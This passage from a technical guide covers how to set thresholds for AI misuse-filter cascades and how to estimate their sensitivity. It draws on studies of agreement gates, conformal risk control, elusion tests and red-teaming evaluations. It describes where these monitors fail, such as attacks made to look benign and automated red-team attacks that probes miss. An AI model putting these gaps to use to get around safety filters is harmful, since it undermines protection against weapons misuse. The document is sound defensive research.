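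*HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agreement gate on simulated alarms from water networks. An alarm could come from a cyberattack, a physical fault such as a burst pipe, a normal change in operation or a faulty sensor, and the last two counted as benign. Each alarm went to Jev, a fast commercial model that answers in about a second, and to a set of six hand-written rules. If both gave the same benign cause, the system closed the alarm. If they did not, or if Jev failed to return an answer, a large language model reviewed the alarm, typically in about 30 seconds.

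The table shows the effect of requiring the rules to agree, averaged over eight test sets.

| | Jev alone can release | Jev and the rules must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms released | 45% | 29% |
| Released alarms with the cause correctly identified | 75% | 83% |
| Physical faults released per test set | 8.4 | 1.9 |

With the gate, the system dismissed far fewer physical faults. On two new test sets, the gate cut the language model's reviews by 35% and 38%, and Mu and colleagues found no loss in average accuracy.

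Despite that average, the gate performed badly on attacks in one of the new sets. This set contained kinds of event that the researchers had not used in designing the system, some of them chosen to resemble other causes. The gate dismissed 76 of the set's 200 alarms, including 21 of its 50 attacks (42%). The language model reviewer was also poor at recognising these attacks. On its own, it treated 20 of the 50 as serious, and behind the gate the number fell to 15. The accuracy score still rose slightly, because it averages over all four causes and the gate did well on the harmless ones.

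A misuse filter would face the same difficulty, since people who want forbidden help try to make their requests look ordinary. Both checks can misclassify such a request as harmless. Mu and colleagues suggest tightening the gate by also requiring a low probability of attack from Jev. A misuse filter could similarly release an exchange only when both checks score it well below their thresholds. The developer would still need to test the gate on harmful cases deliberately written to look harmless, and count the misses on those cases separately from the average.

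### Giving each flagged item its own verdict

A second stage may receive flags in bundles, such as all the flagged exchanges from one account. If it gives one verdict for the whole bundle, it can't clear a false alarm without also clearing any real case in the same bundle.

*Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in website security. A vulnerability scanner sends test requests to a website, looks for signs of security holes, and groups related findings into alerts. The researchers compared a language model that judged whole alerts with one that judged each finding, or "case", separately.

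A scanner run on 200 test cases from two deliberately insecure websites reported 91 findings, of which 70 were real and 21 were false alarms. It grouped the findings into about 30 alerts, and the false alarms were concentrated in about five alerts that also contained real findings.

| | False alarms remaining | Real findings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 21 | 70 |
| Best result when judging whole alerts | 12 | 45 |
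| Judging each case | 11 | 48 |
| Judging each case, with more detailed instructions | 11 | 54 |

Judging each case separately did better on both measures, but the differences are tiny, and the gain from the more detailed instructions was not statistically significant. The stronger argument for separate verdicts is that they can always reproduce a verdict on a bundle, by giving every case in it the same verdict. A system that judges whole bundles can't keep some cases in a bundle and reject others. With a second scanner, 26 of the 27 false alarms were bundled into alerts with real findings, so no verdict on whole alerts could have removed those 26 without also losing real findings. Judging each case removed 8 of the 27 false alarms and kept 48 of the 55 real findings.

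Even the best version would be unacceptable as a filter for severe misuse. It removed about half of the false alarms but also discarded 16 of the 70 real findings (23%). Thirteen of those 16 came from one type of database attack, for which the model rejected most findings whether they were real or not (13 of 18 real findings and 10 of 12 false alarms). It removed no false alarms for the other three types.

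When Sun and colleagues used the same language model by itself as a first-stage detector on all 200 cases, it caught every real vulnerability but also flagged 85% of the harmless cases. As a second stage, with different instructions and evidence, it dismissed far too many real vulnerabilities. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with high sensitivity as a detector will remain as sensitive when it is used to clear false alarms.

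The second stage removed more false alarms when it had better evidence. In the main test, it sent each request to the website again, examined the new response, and removed 10 false alarms. When it had only the scanner's saved response, it removed 7. A misuse filter usually can't get equivalent evidence, because nobody can safely test whether instructions for a weapon would work.

Some AI misuse is visible only across several exchanges, a complication that website scanners mostly avoid, so a second stage that examines each exchange in isolation could miss it. Reading exchanges together can also help clear false alarms, as it did when Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged discussions of the news. The second stage can get both benefits if it reads all the exchanges together but judges each one separately. A suspicious pattern across the exchanges can then justify keeping a flag, without a harmless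 majority clearing an exchange that should stay flagged.

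## Setting thresholds that protect sensitivity

A developer can turn the demand for near-perfect sensitivity into a limit on the miss rate, usually written α. The best threshold is then the one that raises the fewest false alarms without breaking the limit:

minimise the false positive rate, subject to: miss rate ≤ α

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) poses the same problem for language models that screen requests. The goal is to let through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below α.

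Any filter can meet the limit by flagging everything. The quality of the classifier determines how many false alarms the limit costs.

### Why accuracy and F1 are the wrong targets

Suppose the developer in the running example has to choose between two thresholds for the same classifier.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges missed, of 100 | 1 | 50 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 99,999 | 10 |
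| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.9994% |
| F1 | 0.2% | 62.5% |

Accuracy and F1 are both higher at the high threshold, which misses half of the harmful exchanges. When harm is rare, misses barely lower accuracy. F1 excludes the harmless exchanges that the filter correctly clears, but it still counts one miss as no worse than one false alarm. Like precision, it also changes with prevalence, so the threshold with the best F1 on a test set may not have the best F1 on live traffic.

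### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The Neyman–Pearson lemma describes the filter with the lowest false positive rate for a given limit on misses. The filter uses a likelihood ratio for each kind of exchange, which is how common that kind is among harmful exchanges divided by how common it is among harmless ones. It flags everything above a cutoff on this ratio, with the cutoff as high as the limit on misses allows.

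The invented figures below show why. Clearing a kind of exchange avoids false alarms but uses up some of the allowed misses.

| Kind of exchange | Share of harmful exchanges | Share of harmless exchanges | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed questions about dangerous agents | 90% | 0.1% | 900 |
| General virology | 9% | 2% | 4.5 |
| School chemistry | 0.9% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Everything else | 0.1% | 87.9% | 0.001 |

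With a limit of 1%, the developer can clear the last two kinds, which contain exactly 1% of the harmful exchanges. The false positive rate is then 2.1%. Clearing general virology as well would lower it to 0.1%, but the filter would miss another 9% of the harmful exchanges.

The best filter therefore needs only one score and one threshold. The score can be the likelihood ratio or anything else that ranks exchanges in the same order. An accurate estimate of the probability of harm would work, because that probability rises with the ratio.

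A real classifier only approximates this ranking, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that a particular filter is the best one. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives a more practical method for setting the threshold of any trained classifier so that the limit on misses very probably holds.

### A threshold with a guarantee

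The highest threshold that misses no more than a fraction α of the harmful cases in a calibration set will often miss more than α of new ones. When Tong and colleagues simulated this method 1,000 times with a limit of 5%, only about half of the thresholds kept the true miss rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the miss rate over several parts of the data, did no better. The threshold ends up too high when the calibration cases are slightly easier to detect than usual, which happens about half the time.

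Their own method builds in a margin. The developer sorts the scores of the n harmful calibration cases and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest, so that k − 1 of the cases fall below it. Then:

chance that the true miss rate exceeds α ≤ chance that a Binomial(n, α) count is at most k − 1

A Binomial(n, α) count is the number of successes in n independent trials, each with probability α of success. Exactly a fraction α of all harmful exchanges score below some value q. The threshold is too high only if it is above q, which means at most k − 1 calibration cases scored below q. Each case had probability α of scoring below q, so the number that did is a Binomial(n, α) count. This holds for any classifier and any pattern of scores.

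The most cautious choice is k = 1, which puts the threshold at the lowest score of any calibration case. The chance of a bad threshold is then (1 − α)ⁿ, which must be no more than 5% for 95% confidence. The first row of the table gives the number of harmful cases this requires, and the other rows give the number required if one or two cases are allowed to fall below the threshold.

| Calibration cases below the threshold | Miss rate of at most 5% | At most 1% | At most 0.1% |
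|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| One | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| Two | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

Guaranteeing a miss rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many harmful cases. With only 50 harmful cases, a developer can't guarantee a miss rate below about 5.8%, even if its threshold catches all 50. In the running example, that rate would allow almost six missed exchanges a day.

The cases used to set the threshold must be separate from the training cases, which makes the shortage worse. Tong and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, but only 60 of their 6,365 historical records preceded a mass killing. Half went to training, leaving 30 to set the threshold. They suggest that a forecaster who used their best classifier and wanted a false positive rate of no more than 40% could reasonably settle for 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 20%.

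With more cases, the threshold also depends less on any single one. When k = 1, the threshold is the lowest score among the harmful cases, so one odd or mislabelled case can lower it enough to cause many false alarms. With 1,000 harmful cases and a 1% limit on the miss rate, the developer can use the fifth-lowest score, which leaves four cases below the threshold. The obvious method would leave ten cases, or 1%, below it, but the true miss rate would then have about a 58% chance of exceeding the limit.

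### Limiting the average miss rate

Conformal risk control needs fewer cases because it makes a weaker promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general rule that, for a misuse filter, amounts to choosing the highest threshold for which:

(calibration cases missed + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

If a new harmful exchange resembles the n calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. With the threshold at the lowest calibration score, the filter misses the new exchange only if its score is the lowest of all, which has a probability of 1 in n + 1.

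| | Cases for 5% | Cases for 1% | Cases for 0.1% | Best limit with 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below the limit with 95% confidence | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 5.8% |
| Average miss rate below the limit | 19 | 99 | 999 | 2.0% |

The average here covers all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, as well as new exchanges. With 99 cases and a limit of 1%, the developer's actual threshold has a 37% chance of a true miss rate above 1%, and a 5% chance of one above 3%.

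Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on software that marks tumours in medical images, with a limit of 10% on the share of tumour pixels missed. The miss rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, as intended. But its standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits probably exceeded 10%.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared the two kinds of guarantee on filters that check a model's output as it is generated. They suggest that the high-confidence version may be preferable when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough calibration cases. Weapons misuse meets the first condition, but calibration cases are scarce. A developer deploys only one threshold at a time, so if that threshold is poor, it doesn't help that other calibration sets would have produced better ones.

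Neither guarantee improves the classifier. Schirmer and colleagues mainly limited false alarms rather than misses, and all their methods stayed within that limit on red-teaming conversations. But the safety model that supplied the scores had not been trained for this task, and the methods caught less than 80% of the unsafe conversations. If a developer limited misses instead, the model's weakness would cause additional false alarms.

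### What both guarantees assume

Both methods assume that the harmful calibration cases resemble the harmful exchanges the filter will face. Tong and colleagues require independent cases from the same source. Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, which means that the cases, including the new one, are equally likely in any order. The classifier must also stay fixed, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) specifies, so a developer who retrains the filter has to calibrate it again. An activation probe also needs recalibration if the developer updates the protected model, because the activations will change.

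Misuse filters rarely satisfy the first assumption. Their calibration cases mostly come from red-teamers, experts and language models, while future cases will come from real users with their own aims and methods. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests of the kinds in its calibration set, but 5% of real harmful requests are of a new kind that it always misses. Its true miss rate is about 6%, and collecting more calibration requests of the old kinds would not reveal the problem.

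Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold using only short prompts, some ordinary and some attacks. At that threshold, their selected probe's miss rate depended heavily on the type of attack. It missed 2.4% of attacks that used existing jailbreaks but 42% of attacks from automated red-teaming.

If the developer knows or can estimate how the mix of cases will change, they can correct for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to give more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that will be more common in use. The correction doesn't work for kinds that are missing from the calibration set.

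A developer who doesn't know the mix of attacks can calibrate for each kind separately and use the lowest of the resulting thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this keeps the average miss rate for each kind within its limit. However, calibrating separately takes many more cases. A 1% limit at 95% confidence for each of five kinds would need 299 cases of each, or 1,495 in all.

### When the filter gives no usable score

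Some filters have no threshold to adjust. A reasoning monitor may return only a label, and Jawad and colleagues note that many hosted language models don't provide the probabilities behind their answers. Asking the model for a numerical score helps only a little. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found that the scores language models gave emails took only 10 or 11 different values, so the threshold could move only in large jumps.

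Jawad and colleagues adjust the monitor's written instructions instead. In the simpler of their two methods, a program uses training data to write a set of candidate instructions. The researchers test each candidate on separate harmful cases, keep those whose miss rate is below α with high confidence, and choose the one that lets through the most harmless requests. If no candidate passes, they select none.

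When many candidates are tested on the same cases, a bad one may pass by luck. The researchers therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and 95% confidence overall, each has to pass at 99.95% confidence. To meet a 1% target miss rate, a candidate that misses nothing would then have to be tested on 757 harmful cases instead of 299. On held-out tests covering several kinds of attack on AI applications, the chosen instructions consistently stayed within the target miss rate.

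### Tuning two stages together

The limit on misses applies to the whole cascade, so the developer has to decide how much of it each stage may use. The table shows an invented cascade with three possible thresholds at each stage. Each cell gives the number of harmful exchanges missed per 1,000, followed by the number of harmless exchanges flagged per day. The limit is 10 misses per 1,000, or 1%.

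| First stage | Second stage misses 2 alone | Second stage misses 5 alone | Second stage misses 9 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 2 alone, escalates 10% of traffic | 4 missed, 9,000 flagged | 6 missed, 4,000 flagged | **10 missed, 1,500 flagged** |
| Misses 5 alone, escalates 5% | 6 missed, 7,000 flagged | 8 missed, 3,400 flagged | 11 missed, 1,300 flagged |
| Misses 9 alone, escalates 3% | 10 missed, 5,500 flagged | 11 missed, 2,900 flagged | 14 missed, 1,150 flagged |

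Tuning each stage alone to miss just under 1% gives the bottom-right cell, which has 14 misses and exceeds the limit. A more careful developer might allow each stage half of the limit, which gives the middle cell, with 8 misses and 3,400 false alarms. Two of the allowed misses go unused because the stages miss some of the same exchanges.

The best pair within the limit is in the top-right cell. It has less than half as many false alarms as the middle cell because it gives most of the allowed misses to the second stage, where each allowed miss removes more false alarms. However, the first stage has to escalate twice as much traffic. If the second stage could handle only 5% of traffic, the middle cell would be the best choice.

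Tuning the stages separately also requires more calibration cases. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 0.5% at each stage, with 95% confidence in both guarantees together, the developer would need at least 736 harmful cases. For a single pair of thresholds, 299 cases are enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% for the whole cascade. If the developer uses the same cases to choose among nine pairs, a Bonferroni correction raises this number to 517.

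A developer can avoid the correction by choosing the pair on one set of cases and testing it on another. The developer can also test the pairs in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the most cautious, and stop at the first failure. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses this kind of ordered testing for single thresholds. With either method, the chosen pair needs a true miss rate somewhat below 1%, because a pair at exactly 1% would almost always fail the test.

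A simpler method reduces the problem to one threshold. The developer fixes the first-stage threshold using other data, then runs the whole cascade on the calibration cases. Any case the first stage fails to escalate gets the lowest possible final score. With 1,000 cases and a 1% limit, the developer sets the final threshold at the fifth-lowest score, as before. If the first stage missed two cases, the second stage can miss two more. If the first stage missed five, no second-stage threshold can give the guarantee, and the developer has to lower the first threshold.

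### Setting thresholds by flag rate

For Anthropic's first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of the second-stage classifier so that, running alone, it would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. The first stage had to flag the "vast majority" of examples from internal red-teaming.

The second-stage rule limits false alarms but doesn't set the miss rate. This is practical because ordinary conversations are plentiful, so a developer can measure a flag rate of 0.1% precisely. In 100,000 conversations, the developer would expect 100 flags, and chance would usually change that count by only about 10.

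But the rule doesn't detect a drop in sensitivity. A retrained classifier could catch far fewer attacks and still flag exactly 0.1% of WildChat. Limiting false alarms can reduce sensitivity, as Bista and colleagues found with emails. Their method cut one language model's false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but its sensitivity fell from 93.8% to 87.5%, so the miss rate doubled from 6.2% to 12.5%.

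Even the limit on false alarms depends on how closely WildChat resembles live traffic. Anthropic's single exchange filter, whose threshold was also set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.038% of live traffic. In the running example, that is 3,800 refusals a day instead of 10,000. If Anthropic considered 0.1% acceptable, it could have lowered the threshold on live traffic and probably caught more attacks.

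The first-stage rule does concern sensitivity, but "vast majority" could mean 95% or 99.9%, a fiftyfold difference in misses. The paper also doesn't give the number of examples, so nobody outside the company can calculate what sensitivity the rule guarantees. Red-teamers' attacks are probably harder to catch than most real requests, which would make the rule cautious, but those attacks may also leave out methods that real attackers would use.

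Neither rule sets a target for the cascade as a whole. Anthropic did have red-teamers attack the complete system afterwards, which can reveal weaknesses that no calibration set covers.

Kramár and colleagues at Google used a third approach, choosing the threshold with the lowest weighted error, which counts the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Each miss still counts far more than each false alarm, because harmless exchanges are far more common than harmful ones. In the running example, this weighting would mean accepting ten more misses a day to avoid 100,000 false alarms.

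However, minimizing a weighted error doesn't limit the miss rate. Some weighting would produce the same threshold as a 1% limit on misses, but the developer can't know which one in advance, and the right weighting changes with every new classifier.

Developers could also set one limit on missed misuse and another on false alarms. Sometimes no threshold will satisfy both, which means the classifier isn't good enough for the job. A developer who sets the threshold by flag rate alone would not find this out.

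## Estimating sensitivity when real cases are scarce

After fixing a filter's thresholds, a developer can estimate its sensitivity by running it on labelled harmful cases not used in training or calibration. If the filter misses two of 300 such cases, its estimated sensitivity is 298 ÷ 300, or 99.3%. With a different 300 cases, the filter might have missed none or five, so the developer also needs a confidence interval.

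### Exact intervals

An exact interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every miss rate that could plausibly have produced the result. The 95% interval for two misses in 300 has these limits:

upper limit: the miss rate at which two or fewer misses would have a 2.5% chance = 2.4%

lower limit: the miss rate at which two or more misses would have a 2.5% chance = 0.08%

The sensitivity is therefore between about 97.6% and 99.9%. In the running example, with 100 harmful exchanges a day, that could mean anywhere from more than two misses a day to one every 12 days.

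The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly this close to 100%. Here it gives a range of 98.4% to 100.3%, and if the filter had missed nothing, it would give exactly 100% with no uncertainty. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, use exact limits to check searches meant to find nearly everything. An exact interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, and often more, so, as they note, it isn't necessarily as short as possible.

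### Why results must be split by type of harm

Suppose the 300 cases cover three types of harm, and both misses are in the smallest group.

| Type of harm | Cases | Missed | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 200 | 0 | 100% | 98.2% to 100% |
| Chemical | 80 | 0 | 100% | 95.5% to 100% |
| Cyber | 20 | 2 | 90% | 68% to 98.8% |
| All | 300 | 2 | 99.3% | 97.6% to 99.9% |

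The overall figure obscures a possible weakness in the cyber group and depends on the mix of test cases the developer chose. Cyber cases make up 7% of this test set. If they made up half of real misuse, and the filter missed 10% of them and nothing else, its sensitivity in use would be 95%.

Splitting the results by type of harm makes each interval wider. With only 20 cases, the cyber filter's sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to 98.8%. A developer who wants a useful estimate for each type of harm has to collect enough cases of each type.

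### Looking for misses in released traffic

A test set covers only the cases that someone thought to collect, so a developer might prefer to look for misses in live traffic. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reviewers' labels on flagged exchanges can't show how many harmful exchanges the filter missed. Two services could have identical flagged exchanges even if one had released only harmless exchanges and the other only harmful ones. Reviewers who see only the flags would have the same evidence at both.

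The developer therefore has to label some of the released exchanges. Suppose experts read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful. The developer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of released exchanges are harmful. But the service releases almost 10 million exchanges a day, so there could still be about 10,000 misses a day. That is 100 times the number of harmful exchanges in the running example, so the sample is too small to give a useful estimate of sensitivity.

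Experts would have to label about 7.8 million exchanges, and find none harmful, to show with 95% confidence that the filter released at most one harmful exchange in a day. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that experts would have to label at least 4.5 million exchanges on average if the method has to be reliable wherever the misses are and a perfect filter should pass 95% of the time. This limit applies to any method of choosing what to label, including methods that use earlier labels to decide what to label next.

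### Elusion tests from legal review

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a case. They have software select the documents that look relevant, then check a random sample of the rest. This is an elusion test. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant:

elusion = missed relevant documents ÷ all unreviewed documents

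Elusion differs from the miss rate, which divides the same misses by all relevant documents. In the running example, harmful exchanges are so rare that a filter that flagged nothing would have an elusion of only 0.001%, but a miss rate of 100%.

To turn an elusion test into an estimate of sensitivity, the developer also needs to know how many relevant items the search found. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine a sample from each side:

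sensitivity ≥ fewest found ÷ (fewest found + most missed)

In their example, a search of 100,000 sentences selects 30,000 and excludes 70,000. Reviewers check 300 of the excluded sentences and find nothing relevant, so at most 1.22% of the excluded sentences, or about 855, are relevant. If reviewers also check 300 of the selected sentences and find that half are relevant, then at least 44% of the selected sentences, or about 13,260, are relevant. These two limits add up to 14,115 relevant sentences, so the search found at least 94% of the relevant sentences. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the result holds with 95% confidence.

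The same effort is almost useless for a misuse filter. Suppose reviewers confirm that the cascade caught 98 harmful exchanges in a day, then check 300 released exchanges and find none harmful. As many as 99,000 of the released exchanges could be harmful, so the test shows only that sensitivity is at least 0.1%. The method works for lawyers because relevant documents are often common. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the sample size needed to estimate recall is inversely proportional to prevalence.

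Even in legal work, people read too much into these samples. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample may contain no missed documents and so make recall look perfect when it isn't. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how accurately sampling can measure recall.

An elusion test assumes that the sample is random, that reviewers label it correctly, and that the developer finalized the filter before seeing the labels. If the test turns up a miss and the developer adjusts the filter to catch it, the same sample can't show that the new filter works, so the developer needs a new labeled sample.

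### Sampling where misses are more likely

A developer can find more misses for the same effort by using stratified sampling to check more of the released exchanges that scored just below the threshold. The developer then weights each sampled exchange by the number of exchanges it represents, so that the estimated total isn't distorted.

In one month of the running example, the cascade catches 2,955 of 3,000 harmful exchanges and misses 45. Suppose the second filter narrowly missed 30 of these, and the first filter gave the other 15 very low scores. The developer, who doesn't know any of this, has experts label 3,000 released exchanges from each of three score bands.

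| Score band | Exchanges released | Labelled | Weight of each | Harmful found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 30,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Middle | 3 million | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Very low | 297 million | 3,000 | 99,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 30 misses, which gives a sensitivity of 2,955 ÷ 2,985, or 99.0%. The true figure is 98.5%. A simple random sample of 9,000 would have done much worse, because it would have had only about a 1 in 740 chance of including even one miss.

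A sample of 3,000 from the lowest band has only about a 1 in 6,600 chance of including any of the 15 confident misses. If it did include one, that exchange would add 99,000 to the estimated misses and lower the estimated sensitivity to 3%. The method is unbiased, so it would be right on average over many samples, but nearly every individual sample leaves these misses out.

The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem, because a band with no harmful examples in the sample appears to have no uncertainty. Based on the three misses in the top band, the interval for sensitivity would be about 97.1% to 99.8%. If a new kind of attack had added 1,000 low-scoring misses that month, true sensitivity would have been 74%. But the sample would have had a 99% chance of including none of them, in which case the developer would have calculated the same interval.

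*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Pinterest, which estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. An item's chance of being sampled depends on its number of views and its risk score, and a small minimum probability keeps every item eligible. For three policy areas, samples that used the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

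Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the score to different powers before using it to choose the sample. Using the unmodified score (the first power) narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score. With the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the first, because a few low-scoring items with huge weights dominated the estimate.

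Another simulation used a less accurate risk score. The estimates stayed almost unbiased, but their intervals widened. However, about 0.5% of the simulated items were violations, 500 times the rate of harmful exchanges in the running example, so the sample contained plenty of violations even with a weak score.

A developer can find some of the misuse that the classifier under test confidently scores as harmless by sorting the traffic with a different kind of classifier. Misuse that both classifiers score as harmless would still be very hard to find.

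### Estimating misses from two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. A developer can use the same method, called capture–recapture, with two detectors that examine the same traffic. Reviewers confirm which flags are real, and then:

total harmful cases ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

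sensitivity of A ≈ found by both ÷ found by B

The second formula uses B's confirmed catches as a test set for A. Suppose that of 1,000 harmful exchanges, A catches 900 and B catches 800.

| | Independent errors | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 720 | 760 |
| Estimated total (true total 1,000) | 1,000 | 947 |
| Missed by both | 20 | 60 |
| Estimated to be missed by both | 20 | 7 |
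| Estimated sensitivity of A (true value 90%) | 90% | 95% |

If the errors are independent, the estimates are correct. In the last column, the detectors tend to miss the same exchanges, so the method accounts for only 7 of the 60 joint misses and halves A's apparent miss rate. Two classifiers trained on similar data will probably share misses too. Investigations that begin with user reports or tips from outside the company would make a better second detector, although they may find only a few cases.

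The estimate is still useful as a warning. Shared misses inflate a filter's estimated sensitivity, so if the estimate is already below the required level, the true sensitivity is probably even lower.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to document searches. The method estimates how many relevant documents reviewers have yet to find, so that they can stop once they have probably found enough. The estimator performed well in simulations, but only with a sampling strategy designed for it. In a more cautious version, reviewers stop only when the confidence interval, rather than the best estimate, meets the target.

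### Using a model's labels as well as experts'

Language models can label far more exchanges than experts can, but they make mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of expert labels to correct a large set of model labels:

estimate = model's rate on all cases + (experts' rate − model's rate on the cases that experts also labelled)

Suppose a filter releases 10,000 red-teaming exchanges, and a language model marks 400 of them (4%) as containing harmful answers. Experts then label a random 500 of the 10,000. The model marked 20 of these (4%) as harmful, but it missed seven harmful answers and wrongly marked two harmless ones, so the experts count 25 (5%). Adding the difference between the two sample rates to the model's overall rate gives a corrected estimate of 4% + (5% − 4%) = 5%, or about 500 harmful answers released.

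The experts' sample alone would also have given 5%, but with a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Adding the model's labels reduces the margin to about 1.2 points, because the only uncertainty left is how often the model and the experts disagree. Survey statisticians have long used this idea, which they call the "difference estimator", according to a paper cited by *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026).

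The method requires experts to label a random sample of the same exchanges, and the developer mustn't have tuned the model on those labels. The model doesn't have to be accurate, since a poor model only widens the margin of error.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve the problem of live traffic. If experts checked 3,000 random released exchanges, they would probably agree with the model on all of them. The correction would be zero, but harmful exchanges that the model missed could still make up to 0.1% of released exchanges, which again allows about 10,000 misses a day. The method is most useful on red-teaming data, where harmful answers are common.

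### Splitting the cases

The estimate also depends on how the developer divides labelled cases between training and testing. The easiest way is to shuffle all the cases and set some aside for testing, but cases are often related. One red-teamer may have submitted 50 versions of the same attack. If 40 go into training, the other 10 mostly test whether the filter has memorized those 40.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured this effect for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. One classifier's AUC was 0.997 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts, but 0.912 when it was tested on each dataset after training on the others. It therefore misranked about 1 pair in 330 on familiar datasets and 1 in 11 on unfamiliar ones.

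Standard cross-validation didn't reveal the problem. Testing on each fifth of the data after training on the rest gave an AUC of 0.996, because every fifth contained prompts from every dataset. Cross-validation has to leave out whole groups, such as entire datasets, to be informative.

The right group depends on what the developer wants to know.

| How cases are divided | What the estimate describes |
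|---|---|
| Random rows | Close relatives of attacks the filter has already seen |
| By author | New people, who may use familiar methods |
| By attack family | Methods that were absent from training |
| By time | Misuse that appeared after training ended |

The last three are useful, and a developer can combine them, for instance by testing only on recent attacks from new authors. A time split most closely matches how the service will use the filter, but even the newest test cases can't show how people will adapt to the filter.

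Before splitting the data, the developer should also remove near-duplicates, or at least keep them on the same side of the split. Developers who follow the *Constitutional Classifiers* recipe translate and paraphrase each synthetic example, so one original can have many copies. Copies also make the test set look larger than it is. Suppose 300 test cases are really 30 requests, each written in ten ways, and the filter treats all ten versions alike. If it misses nothing, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 9.5%. Counting all 300 separately would give a limit of 1%.

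*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues) tested its filter on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, split by author. This stops the filter from benefiting from a red-teamer's familiar habits, so the measured sensitivity should be lower and more realistic than with a random split. Splitting by author doesn't guarantee that the attacks were new, because different red-teamers can use the same method.

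However, the researchers used those same exchanges to choose the weights for combining two classifiers. This slightly raises measured sensitivity, because the weights partly fit the quirks of the test set. They also compared window lengths, layers and loss functions on the same data. If they used those results to choose the final design, the best probe's reported attack success rate of 1.4% is probably a little too low.

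The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose a developer tests 20 filters on the same 300 cases, and each has a true miss rate of 2%. Each filter should miss about six cases, but if their errors are independent, the one with the fewest misses will typically miss only two. The developer would then report the 99.3% from the start of this section for a filter whose true sensitivity is 98%. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues could have chosen the weights using half of the red-teamers and reported results on the other half. The later red-teaming of the finished system doesn't have this problem, because it used new attempts.

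The confidence interval should also account for grouping by author. If the 7,000 exchanges were independent, the margin of error on the 1.4% would be about 0.3 percentage points. But one red-teamer's attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so the real margin is wider. A developer can estimate it by repeatedly resampling red-teamers, keeping each one's exchanges together, instead of resampling individual exchanges.

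### What synthetic cases can validate

When developers have few real cases, they often test on harmful requests written by language models. These are good for checking that a filter covers every item in its policy and that an update hasn't broken anything.

Developers can also use real cases to test whether a filter handles changes in wording. In a test described by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, the developer chooses a rewriting method in advance, applies it to a sample of real cases, and counts the cases with at least one version that the filter misses. If the filter catches every version of all 300 cases in a sample, the developer can be 97.5% confident that fewer than 1.2% of such cases have a version it would miss. The result applies only to that rewriting method, and someone trying to get past the filter may use another.

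Synthetic cases can't be used to estimate how often the filter catches real requests unless they resemble those requests in the ways that affect the filter's decisions. The artificial documents that Chen and colleagues used in 2025 apparently didn't. Later comparisons have had mixed results, and most measure something other than a filter's sensitivity.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card reports how often three models gave unsafe responses to cybersecurity prompts, some from real users and some synthetic.

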